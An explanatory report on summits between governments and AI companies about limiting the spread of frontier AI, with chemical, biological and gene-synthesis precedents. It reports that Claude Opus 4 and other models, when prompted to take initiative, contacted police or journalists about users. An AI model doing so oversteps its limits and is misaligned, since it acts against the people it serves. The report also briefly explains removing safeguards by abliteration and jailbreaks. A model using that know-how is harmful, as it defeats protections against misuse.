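# Summits between governments and AI companies on limiting the spread of advanced AI

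## What does it mean to limit the spread of AI, and what are these summits?

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about fifty heads of government, AI company chiefs, researchers and officials, some at the Élysée Palace in Paris and the rest by video. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the leaders of nine countries and the chiefs of nine companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

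Since 2023, governments have met with the private developers of the most capable AI models to try to agree on how developers test a model before release, who may use it, and what a company reports when something goes wrong. Much of the worry is about misuse. A model that helps a security engineer or a biologist can also help an attacker, so it matters who gets it and when. The signatories in Paris, however, asked in their first sentence for AI that is "widely available to all", and they did not write about limiting anyone's access. Calls to limit access and calls to widen it both appear at many of these meetings, sometimes in the same document, and much of the proceedings would seem odd to someone expecting an arms-control conference.

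### What spreads, and by which routes

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier one year may be middling two years later, so anyone who makes a rule about frontier models has to keep updating which models it covers. In the United States, Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a classified process for officials to designate "covered frontier models", as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues explain in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

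Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are good. The trained model is a set of files. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without asking the company that made it. Some companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company cannot recall those copies if it later changes its mind.

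Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Training a model to refuse certain requests changes its weights, so a copy of the weights includes the refusals. The filters that screen questions and answers and the monitoring that flags suspicious accounts are usually separate programs on the developer's servers, so a person who runs a copy of the weights elsewhere can leave them out. That person can also remove the trained refusals, for example through abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edits the weights so that the pattern no longer arises. An attacker who can reach the model only through the developer's servers has to rely on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The developer can watch for jailbreaks and try to block them.

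AI spreads when a model, or the ability to do what it does, reaches more people, firms and states. The ability can spread even if the original model does not. Some writers call this proliferation, a word from nuclear arms control, and others call it diffusion, a word from economics, where it usually describes something welcome.

Suppose a company trains a model that finds flaws in software better than nearly any human specialist. A bank can use it to find and fix flaws in its own systems, but a criminal can use it to find the same flaws and break in. The table shows five routes this hypothetical model could take.

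| Route | How the ability gets out | Who could slow it | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use through the company's service | Customers send in code and receive a list of flaws | The developer, by vetting and closing accounts; the cloud provider that hosts the model; a government, by order | Largely: access can end, but customers keep the flaws they have found |
| Open release of weights | The developer posts the weights for download | The developer, before release; a government with legal power to delay or forbid it | No |
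| Theft of weights | An intruder or an employee copies the weights | The developer and its cloud provider, through security; a government, through warnings and prosecutions | Hardly ever, once a copy is out |
| Distillation | A rival trains its own model on large numbers of the original's answers | The developer and cloud provider, by spotting and blocking bulk questioning; a government, through penalties | No, for what the rival's model has already learned |
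| Independent rediscovery | Another laboratory trains an equally good model itself | Chip makers and cloud providers, by restricting supply; a government, through export controls | No |

The routes affect one another. A rival needs many of the flaw-finding model's answers to distil it, so a developer that vets who can use the service also makes distillation harder. If the developer publishes the weights, a rival can generate as many answers as it likes on its own machines without being monitored. Distillation also tends to transfer only some of the original's abilities, so the rival's model may catch common flaws but miss subtle ones. Someone who steals the weights gets all of the model's abilities but still needs chips to run it, and many chips to run it for many users.

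Rediscovery is the hardest route to block because the company that first built a model can't control whether others work out how to match it. If matching the model costs $400 million today and the cost halves every year, a latecomer will pay $50 million in three years. These figures are invented, and the real rate is an empirical question. Governments can affect rediscovery mainly through the supply of computing power. An export control is a legal rule that requires a licence to send an item abroad. US controls can also require a licence to give a foreign national access to controlled technology within the country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Export controls can make chips scarcer and more expensive for the latecomer, but they can't remove existing knowledge of how to train a model.

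Since four of the five routes are close to irreversible, the practical aim is usually to gain time. For the flaw-finding model, even a few months would help if software makers used the time to run it on their own products and issue repairs before attackers had anything comparable. Tanner and colleagues report that Executive Order 14409 directs the US Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for this kind of work, through which companies and operators of critical infrastructure can voluntarily coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and their repair.

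The Paris Call covers some of the routes by which AI spreads more fully than others. Developers who signed it acknowledged the risk that people will remove safeguards, including through abliteration, but insisted on "preserving the benefits of open-weight development". The text on Government.nl has no clause about stolen weights, distillation or the supply of chips.

### Who meets whom

The most visible meetings are leaders' summits that companies also attend. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The Seoul summit followed in May 2024 and the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets the change of name as a move away from an exclusive focus on safety and towards wider use of AI. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security institute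 RUSI, is gloomier. It finds "deep fractures" between governments, doubts that the series can still do what its founders intended, and considers a narrower effort on security risks more practical.

Company executives have since gained more direct access to national leaders. In June 2026, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce to a working lunch with the leaders of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, at their summit in Évian. Tanner and colleagues call this unprecedented. The November meeting continued those contacts, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Attending such a summit does not commit anyone to anything, and although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part on 9 November, the United States did not sign the Paris Call. Neither did China, Google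 or Meta, as Stanciuc reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

A single government may also meet privately with executives. The host then has no other state to satisfy, and it has leverage over the companies, including public contracts and the threat of regulation. Outsiders learn what the participants choose to publish. In September 2026, executives signed an accord to "self-police" at one such meeting at the White House, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026).

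The technical meetings of government testing institutes get far less publicity. These institutes include the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Both do pre-deployment testing, which means examining a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before the developer releases it. The institutes' meetings are mostly about measurement. If one institute tests hacking skill on toy exercises and another on realistic company networks, nobody can compare the scores, and a company can quote whichever result it prefers. The institutes' forum for such matters is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Paris signatories gave it a role in making test methods and results more comparable, and accessible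 to countries in different regions.

These technical meetings matter because leaders' promises of "rigorous evaluation" mean little until specialists have agreed on what a test should measure and what counts as a bad result.

### What the meetings produce

Four kinds of outcome recur, and they differ in who owes what to whom.

A declaration is a joint statement of aims. It is easy to sign and usually has no penalty attached. It can even be unclear who has signed. The copy of the Paris Call in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, against nine of each on the Dutch list, with a note that the statement remains open to new endorsements.

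A company commitment is more specific, because a named firm promises to do a particular thing, such as publishing the known risks of its models or letting an independent evaluator (one outside the company) examine them. It is still voluntary, so breaking it carries no legal penalty of its own, though the company may get bad press or lose a government's goodwill. One document can contain both kinds of promise. The Paris Call is a declaration, but it also lists things that developers "commit" to do, including keeping the means to shut down models within their control. Developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves open who decides what is appropriate.

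In a bilateral testing agreement, a company and a government body agree on how the body will examine the company's models. CAISI announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024. Unlike a declaration, a testing agreement can give government testers direct access to an unreleased model, but it does not by itself give them the power to stop the model's release.

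Only a binding order can legally force an unwilling company to comply. In June 2026, the week before the G7 leaders' lunch with executives, the Trump administration issued a directive that kept foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models, according to the trade news site SecurityWeek. The administration acted alone, not through a summit, and news of the directive overshadowed the G7 summit.

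Executive Order 14409 binds federal agencies, but its framework for developers is voluntary. Developers who take part give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The order expressly rules out any compulsory licence or permit. Tanner and colleagues add that it does not directly mention testing and gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond determining whether a model is "covered". They find it unclear whether this access will contribute to CAISI's evaluations or run alongside them.

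### Narrower access, or wider

"Limiting spread" covers measures of very different severity. A mild one is to delay a release for some weeks, after which everyone gets the model. A stricter one is vetted access, where the developer releases the model, or only its riskier functions, to users approved by the company or a government. For the flaw-finding model, banks and operating-system makers might get access first, and the public later or never. Governments can also limit access by country. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that the G7 discussed access to leading American models for "trusted partners" at Évian. Refusing users by nationality is stricter still. The June directive did this, even to citizens of allied states, and according to reports at the time it made no exception for trustworthy users.

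The governments at these meetings do not all favour restriction. SecurityWeek reported that after the G7 lunch Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognise the dangers of frontier models, but criticised their reaction as "strictly nationalist". There is a security argument for his complaint as well as a commercial one. A country without access to the flaw-finding model cannot use it to fix flaws in the systems that run its hospitals and power stations, and it remains exposed to any attacker who gets the same ability another way.

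For governments without frontier developers of their own, dependence is the more immediate fear. In November 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and his co-authors warned "mid-sized economies" that countries that can neither build cutting-edge models nor obtain the hardware to train them must choose "between dependence and weakness" (Paris Peace Forum, *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI*, 2025). The same concern appeared in the consultations for the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help in acquiring the skills and infrastructure to use and shape AI) first, while most other groups put safety at the top.

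On 13 November 2026, four days after the Paris Call, the 27 heads of the European Union's member states held their first summit devoted to AI, in Dublin. Afterwards they called for faster adoption of AI while continuing to contain its risks, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). In December Macron hosted again, this time with the Dutch prime minister. At that summit eight European companies, including Airbus, Siemens and Mistral AI, pledged to cooperate on speeding up AI development, according to *Opt giganți industriali ai Europei își unesc forțele*, which draws on an AFP dispatch. A meeting between leaders and company chiefs may therefore have nothing to do with limiting AI.

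China is offering countries an alternative to restriction. On the day the Évian summit closed, its foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join a new organisation for AI cooperation, and 29 countries later signed the founding agreement. China has also been offering models cheaply or for free. Experts at a closed discussion in July, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, were unimpressed by the organisation and thought China had done more for other countries' capabilities by releasing its models openly than through diplomacy. They also noted that several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable. Meanwhile, many members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on the supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, were asking the US government for reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models.

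## Why do governments need the companies in the room?

The Pax Silica members raised their worry about access with the US government, but private companies own the models. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls AI risk a "public problem in private hands" and describes how unusual private ownership is for a technology with so many military uses. Government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the development of nuclear technology, and the early internet grew out of research at DARPA, a Pentagon agency. But companies have dominated AI since the arrival of deep learning, the method behind today's models. The United States has about 74% of the world's computing power, and private owners hold almost 94% of that share.

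### What each side holds

A frontier developer has the model, including unreleased versions. It also has records of what customers ask, which can reveal misuse that nobody outside the company would notice. In February 2024, OpenAI detected state-linked hackers who were using AI to refine malware. The developer employs the people who trained the model and know where it tends to fail, and it normally chooses the release date. A government without any of this could pass a law on frontier models and still not know which models the law should cover.

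Companies often cannot tell how dangerous a model's answer is. If a model explains a step in building a nuclear weapon, the developer's physicists may not know whether the step is in textbooks or is secret, because the documents that would settle the matter are classified. Anthropic has therefore worked since early 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, to assess its models. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) add that only governments have law-enforcement information and data from government computer systems. They think developing defences may require combining such data with the companies' models, which neither side could do alone.

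Governments can also use legal powers to get information from companies. The US Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president subpoena information from industry for national defence, and the government carried out 17 industrial assessments under that provision between 2018 and 2024. President Joe Biden used it in October 2023 to make AI developers report regularly on their most capable models. Critics objected that he was stretching a wartime power to regulate private industry in peacetime, and the Trump administration ended the requirement in January 2025. The act lapsed that September, and Congress had not renewed it by 1 November. Even with such a power, officials need to know enough about the technology to ask for the right documents.

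A company cannot negotiate a treaty or settle a dispute over export controls with a foreign government. It would also struggle to organise restraint among its competitors, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing among themselves to limit supply. An invitation from a head of government gives rivals a legitimate reason to meet and means that someone other than a competitor proposes the terms, although it does not exempt them from competition law.

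Governments can't easily replace the companies with their own experts because they pay much less. The best-paid AI evaluation job in NIST's budget request for 2025 had a salary of $164,000, while OpenAI was offering evaluators $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares. Testing a frontier model takes the same skills as training one, so people who can test models can earn more by training them. CAISI received only $10–20 million in the 2025 fiscal year, and UK AISI was due to receive $88 million for 2026. Zelikow and colleagues insist that companies "should not grade their own homework", yet they accept that government agencies may lack the expertise and equipment to do all the testing themselves. Most government testers therefore depend to some degree on the firms they examine.

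### What officials miss when they rely on goodwill

Until November 2025, the US government relied largely on companies to volunteer information about unreleased models, and Egan and colleagues found that some volunteered much more than others. OpenAI and Anthropic routinely gave government testers early access to their main models. The model cards (documents in which developers describe their models) for Google's Gemini 2.5 and xAI's Grok 4 did not explicitly mention sharing information with the government. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google and xAI have since narrowed this gap, at least formally.

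The evidence here is a little thin, because a company may share information without mentioning it in a model card, and Egan and colleagues say only that the extent of the sharing was unclear. But an official in 2025 may have had much the same difficulty. If two developers report worrying test results and two others report nothing, the second two may have safer models, may have tested less thoroughly, or may have withheld their results.

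Developers have reasons to keep quiet. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4, when test prompts encouraged it to take initiative, often tried to contact the police or journalists about serious misconduct by users. The company drew criticism, and later tests found similar behaviour in several competitors' models, whose makers had escaped the bad press. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer, which Egan and colleagues do not name, not to work with the government on assessments of chemical, biological, nuclear and similar risks, because cooperation might expose it to liability or regulation. Government expertise matters most for these assessments.

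Without the companies in the room, officials mainly lose time. Once a frontier model has an ability, cheaper, foreign or open-weight models tend to have it soon afterwards, so an early look at one company's model is also a preview of what many people will soon have. Hospitals and power companies need time to strengthen their networks, and a biodefence programme takes even longer. If a dangerous ability becomes widely available nine months after a developer first finds it in a test, a government that hears about it at once has nine months to prepare. A government that hears about it only at the product launch, six months after the test, has three.

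### What the companies want

Some executives have described the dangers as starkly as any official. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the US Senate in 2023 that AI "represents a grave threat to U.S. national security" because it could let many more people carry out large biological attacks. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Congress in 2025 that the new era called for "humility and some caution". They may well mean it, but a worried company can add safeguards without going to a summit, and companies also have commercial reasons to go.

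One reason for companies to attend is to get a single predictable rule in place of many. By one count, American states considered up to 700 AI-related bills in 2024, though critics thought the count was too broad. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, complained in July 2025 of a "patchwork of regulations" that made no sense for the country. McNaughton (2025), who helped write US export rules for AI chips and now advises companies, argues in *AI National Security Policy* that whether industry can comply with a policy matters more than whether the policy is good or bad. That principle suits her clients, and she concedes that industry is biased. The companies got some of this language into the Paris Call. The text on Government.nl lists a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework" among the points of consensus, and its clause on liability for large-scale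 damage mentions "legal certainty" for AI companies as well as protection for victims.

Companies also want any restraint to apply to their rivals too. If one developer spends two months strengthening its safeguards while another launches an equally good model, the first may lose customers for good. Both might accept the delay if each could count on the other to do the same. That assurance matters more as precautions become more expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic have added biosecurity safeguards to recent models under their own policies, and Egan and colleagues expect that future models may need costlier measures or later releases.

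Governments also control access to markets, including their own purchases. The US Defense Department awarded leading AI companies $200 million contracts in July 2025. In the same month, major American developers signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks for documentation and safety evaluations. The size of the EU market gives companies a reason to stay on good terms with its regulators, but this matters more to some companies than to others. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only one chapter.

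Public trust affects sales too. In a 2024 survey by the Pew Research Center, twice as many Americans expected AI to harm the country over the next two decades as expected it to help. Egan and colleagues compare this with early aviation, whose leaders asked for federal safety rules because nervous passengers would not fly without them. Herbert Hoover remarked in 1921 that it was the only industry in favour of "having itself regulated by government". Egan and colleagues cite nuclear power as a warning. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the United States approved no new reactors for more than thirty years, which hurt even careful operators. The aviation example is less encouraging for summits than it appears, because passengers came to trust a regulator that could enforce its standards, and nobody at a summit has that power.

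Companies' wish to head off stricter law is harder to document, since they rarely announce it. When the White House asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported voluntary information sharing with the government. A company would take this position whether it wanted to help or to avoid compulsion. Zelikow and colleagues suggest a bargain that might suit either kind of company. Governments would begin with voluntary guidance and use it to define "safe harbors", practices that give a company some legal protection if it follows them. The later discussion of binding law covers whether such bargains let the industry write its own rules.

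### Chemical firms at Canberra

Before the 1990s, governments negotiating arms control could mostly ignore private industry. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), written for the US Congress, mentions only a few exceptions, such as inspections of missile factories. Industry was harder to ignore with chemical weapons because some of their ingredients also go into ordinary products. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used up in making inks and dyes, and is one chemical step away from mustard gas.

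The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but not their possession, and Iraq used them against Iran in the 1980s. In 1984 the United States proposed a full ban with intrusive inspections. Chemical companies from around the world took an active part in the negotiations from 1986, according to *Genesis and Historical Development* by India's National Authority CWC.

In September 1989, Australia brought governments and the chemical industry together in Canberra. In *Speech at Opening Dinner Government/Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons, Canberra*, Prime Minister Hawke (1989) welcomed nearly 70 governments (65, according to his press release the following week; Hawke, 1989) and called it the first time anyone had asked a major industry as a whole to take part in disarmament. He told the companies that they had "nothing to fear, and much to gain". He warned that honest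 traders would remain under suspicion without a treaty, whereas credible inspections would let them sell freely for any civil purpose. The industry badly needed a better reputation. Less than five years earlier, gas from a Union Carbide plant had killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India.

On the third day of the conference, representatives of companies that made 95% of the world's chemicals promised to help achieve a global ban on chemical weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* describes months of private negotiation beforehand among the American, European, Japanese and Australian industries. In a seven-point statement, they supported destroying all stockpiles and the plants that produced the weapons. Developing countries had held out longest because they feared a ban would slow their economic growth. Libya and Syria, both suspected of having or developing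 chemical weapons, boycotted the conference. But they depended largely on foreign suppliers for the ingredients, so having those suppliers there partly made up for the two governments' absence.

The pledge did not settle how inspectors could check a factory without learning its trade secrets, which had been a key issue in the treaty talks in Geneva. Negotiators worked on this partly through trial inspections, in which a team visits a working plant under draft rules and finds out which records, samples and rooms it needs to see to rule out weapons production. This turns a general fear of spying into a list of specific problems, some of which turn out to be manageable. An archive list at CBW Events includes an Australian paper on one such trial from June 1986, and Australia was still submitting results to the Conference on Disarmament in February 1992. Informal talks also helped. IDSA (2012),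 an Indian defence institute, credits a 1991 study of thiodiglycol by SIPRI and the scientists' network Pugwash with clarifying many technical questions about inspecting industry.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, contains several results of this work. American chemical firms helped develop its rules on "managed access", under which inspectors and the host state negotiate what the inspectors may see. The state can withhold secrets, but it must then make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions another way. *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper by the International Council of Chemical Associations for the treaty's second review conference, says the industry also contributed to the treaty's annex on confidentiality. The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules, with the strictest controls on those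 that have the fewest commercial uses. It also bans trade in Schedule 2 chemicals, many of which are ingredients of weapons, with countries that have not joined, which gives those countries a reason to join.

Canberra was only one of the causes. Bernauer's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide written during the talks, places it in a year of rapid progress that had begun with a conference of governments in Paris. Governments already wanted a ban, and the companies' main contribution was to make it possible to inspect for compliance.

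### Why the biological protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspection system. Negotiators spent six years on a protocol that would have added one, with yearly declarations from relevant laboratories and factories, visits to them, and investigations of suspected violations. They copied the managed-access rules almost word for word from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

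Drug companies had more to lose from a visit than most chemical firms. According to a bill in the US Congress, a single bacterial strain could represent a large part of a company's investment, and a strain can grow again from a tiny sample. A Russian visit to a Pfizer plant in 1994, which the US State Department handled badly, had also made the industry wary of foreign inspectors.

*Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, August 2000) sets out what members of the drug makers' association PhRMA and of the Federation of American Scientists could jointly support. Both groups accepted declarations and investigations of suspected violations. They disagreed about routine visits, which the scientists thought essential and the industry thought too risky for its secrets and reputation. Both wanted American law to let each site's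 manager, rather than the government, decide what visitors could see.

On 25 July 2001 the United States became the only country to reject the protocol, according to *The Power of Prevention* (2001), an article in the journal *Environmental Health Perspectives*. This blocked its adoption, which required the consent of all 56 participants. An American review had found 37 serious problems in the text. According to the security organisation NTI, US officials concluded that inspections would endanger biodefence research and trade secrets without stopping a determined violator. Other governments considered the draft flawed but reasonable.

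Industry was partly responsible for this outcome. Its demands for managed access weakened the proposed inspections, and this weakness then became an argument against the protocol. But the government made the decision, and it had secrets of its own in its biodefence laboratories. The official American statement, which Dando and Whitby (2024) quote, named national security ahead of confidential business information.

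The chemical treaty also had more practical testing behind it than the biological protocol. Australia reported on its first trial inspection of a chemical plant more than six years before the treaty opened for signature. In the United States, a group of industry experts was still drawing up detailed plans for trial inspections of biological sites in 2004, three years after the protocol had collapsed (CSIS 2004). The experts were testing whether inspectors could monitor the ban without exposing trade or defence secrets. Earlier trials might have persuaded some opponents, though probably not those whose real concern was biodefence. Donald Mahley, the US ambassador who delivered the rejection, later said that the United States was also uneasy because many negotiators had treated the chemical treaty as a model for biology.

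### Gene synthesis and the firms that stay out

Gene synthesis companies agreed on safety checks without a treaty. Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, mostly for medicines, crops or basic research. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) describes how a reporter from *The Guardian* ordered a segment of smallpox DNA in 2006 and had it delivered to a London flat. Three years later, five suppliers with about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, according to *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. They all agreed to compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and to look into who was placing it.

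NTI estimates that about one order in five likely goes unscreened, although some suppliers outside the consortium may do their own checks. A malicious buyer can go to a supplier that doesn't screen, so screening by most of the industry gives less protection than the 80% figure suggests. It stops careless buyers and those who don't know which suppliers to avoid.

Suppliers that stay out also put pressure on those that take part. The Center for Health Security (2025) at Johns Hopkins University points out that companies can save money by not screening, so the market favours them. Falling prices make this worse. A $5 check (an invented figure) would add 5% to a $100 order but 25% to a $20 order. NTI warns that this burden is straining the voluntary system. Companies that screen therefore have good reason to want a law that makes everyone screen, and AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) makes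 a pro-business case for uniform standards.

Even the companies that screen follow two different voluntary standards, and no law requires them to report a suspicious order, according to *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024) by NSCEB, a commission set up by the US Congress. The commission also doubted that any screening would stop a skilled state or group, which could make the DNA itself. AI can also weaken screening. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that protein-design tools could produce variants of ricin and other toxins that got past commercial screening software. Microsoft worked with industry and government on repairs, some of which were still incomplete at the start of November.

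### How far the precedents apply to AI

Frontier AI shares several features with these technologies. Defenders and attackers can use the same model, and the private companies that own the models have secrets that an outside examiner might expose. Experience with managed access shows that an examiner need not see everything. A government tester can often learn what a model can do without receiving a copy of the weights.

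Model weights are physically very different from chemicals, however. A factory that uses up its thiodiglycol must buy more, so inspectors can compare what it bought with what it made and sold. They can't do this with weights, because copying them is easy and a thief leaves the original in place. Easy copying also limits what the companies at a meeting can do about governments that stay away. Libya and Syria needed new deliveries from abroad, but a state that has downloaded an open-weight model needs nothing more from the developer.

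Few companies develop frontier AI, so they are easier to bring together than the chemical industry was, with its many national associations. But each absence also matters more. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, and either could release a model that undid much of the signatories' restraint.

Chemical firms also had little to give up, because the most tightly controlled chemicals had very few commercial uses and the firms could go on selling nearly everything else. For an AI developer, the dangerous ability may be the one customers are paying for. Both banks and thieves would want the flaw-finding model, for example. AI companies will therefore probably be less enthusiastic than the chemical firms Australia dealt with in 1989.

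The most important difference from Canberra may be that governments have not agreed on any ability that an AI model must not have. At Canberra, they were negotiating a treaty against a kind of weapon whose use the world had condemned since 1925, and 149 countries had reaffirmed that condemnation earlier in the year. Inspectors knew what to look for, and companies could prove their innocence by showing that they did not make such weapons. There is also no treaty that cuts countries off from AI trade if they decline to take part. In these respects the AI meetings are more like the gene-synthesis consortium, whose members bear costs that their competitors can avoid.

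Even a treaty would have trouble keeping up with the industry. Formal negotiation of the Chemical Weapons Convention began in 1984, and it came into force in 1997. By the second review conference, the International Council of Chemical Associations was complaining that some of the treaty's definitions no longer fitted the industry. The definition of a "plant site", for instance, assumed a single operator, but many chemical plants had moved into industrial parks where the site manager could not always let inspectors into every part. A definition of a frontier model can become outdated much faster, in two years rather than about twenty.

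## What have governments and companies agreed since 2023?

Governments and AI companies have produced short voluntary texts, some of them a single page long, and have not tried to negotiate anything like the Chemical Weapons Convention. None of the texts sets a penalty. The table lists the main meetings and texts, and a dash means that no promise on the point is known.

| Date | Host and text | Companies | Testing | Information sharing | Who may obtain models or weights |
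|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House: voluntary commitments | Seven at first, eight more that September, Apple in July 2024 | By insiders and outsiders, before release | With governments and other companies, on dangers and attempts to get round safeguards | Only staff who need them may handle unreleased weights |
| 2 November 2023 | UK, Bletchley Park: chair's statement on safety testing | Ten named as taking part | Before and after release, with a growing role for governments | Governments to share results with countries where the model will be deployed | – |
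| 21 May 2024 | South Korea and UK, Seoul: Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 at first, four more later | Against risk thresholds that each company sets | Public where possible; sensitive details to home governments | Security for unreleased weights; no release if the risk stays above a threshold |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France and India, Paris: leaders' statement | None (governments only) | – | – | Wider access as an aim |
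| February 2026 | India, New Delhi: leaders' declaration and company commitments | American and Indian developers | More tests in different languages and settings | Anonymised statistics on how people use AI | Wider access as an aim |
| June 2026 | France, Évian: G7 lunch with executives | Six invited | – | – | Leaders discussed access for "trusted partners" |
| 29 September 2026 | White House: Accord on Super Intelligence | Six | Internal controls, checked by an outside auditor | Reports to a board committee; regular meetings among the companies | – |
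| 9 November 2026 | France: Paris Call | Nine on the Dutch list of 10 November | A common framework, with independent evaluation "where appropriate" | Publication of non-sensitive findings; incident alerts | – |
| 4 December 2026 | King Charles III, London: Dumfries House Principles | Executives of six attended the launch | – | – | – |

### From the White House to Seoul

On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised that internal and external testers would try to make each new model misbehave before its release. The testers would check whether the model could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, hack, or copy itself. The companies also promised to tell governments and one another about dangerous abilities and attempts to bypass safeguards. They intended to keep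 these promises until regulation covered much the same issues. Biden brokered a second round with other companies that September, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

The promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than any then on the market, and the text listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of the existing frontier. The commitments therefore didn't require a company that only matched GPT-4 to test its model, even if that model was just as dangerous. Of the routes described earlier, they covered the first developer to reach an ability but not those that rediscovered it.

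The companies were unusually specific about weights. They promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, give access only to staff whose jobs required it, store the files in a secure environment and run a programme to detect insiders who might steal them. Meta had published the weights of its Llama 2 model three days before the announcement, but it could sign and continue this practice because the promises covered only unreleased weights.

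The summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 produced two texts. On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement about the risks and promise of AI. On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China met to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the chair of that session, lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately.

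In the statement, each government recognised its "increasing role" in ensuring that someone outside the company evaluates frontier models developed in its country. Governments would then plan to share the results with countries where the model will be deployed, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". If an American company wanted to sell the flaw-finding model to British hospitals, the United States would ensure that outsiders tested it and would share the results with Britain, which would remain responsible for protecting its own citizens. A country where nobody plans to deploy the model would receive nothing under this clause, although an attacker elsewhere could still use the model against it.

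Much of the statement's language is cautious. Participants "recognised the importance" of working together, and governments "will plan to collaborate". Developers accepted a responsibility to design and run safety tests, but the statement does not oblige them to give a government access to an unreleased model. Britain may have made the firmest commitment. It launched the body now called UK AISI and gave it a first deadline, to have its evaluations ready for the next generation of models, some of which were due in 2024.

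Companies promised more in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four more joined later. The original signatories included one developer from China (Zhipu AI), two from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute) and two from South Korea (Naver and Samsung). No Chinese developer appears on any available list of company signatories to a 2026 text.

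Each Seoul signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris. The framework would be built around thresholds, which are levels of risk that the company would consider intolerable unless it could reduce them. For example, the developer of the flaw-finding model might set a threshold at the ability to break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. It would then say in advance how it will test for that ability, what safeguards it will add if the model has it, and what it will do if those are not enough. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". No other text in the table includes a promise by a company to withhold a dangerous model from everyone.

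The companies were to set their own thresholds, with input from outsiders such as their home governments "as appropriate", so a company could comply by choosing a threshold it didn't expect to reach. The later discussion of voluntary pledges covers how well the companies kept these promises.

In Seoul, companies also agreed to explain publicly how they were carrying out the commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They would share what they withheld with trusted parties, including their home governments. Anthropic's most sensitive findings would therefore go to the US government and Zhipu's to its rival, the Chinese government, and the text contains no promise that either government will pass them on.

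At the same summit, the ten countries and the EU that took part in the Bletchley testing session agreed that their safety institutes should cooperate. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science grew out of this agreement, and the Paris Call later gave it a role.

### Paris, New Delhi and Évian

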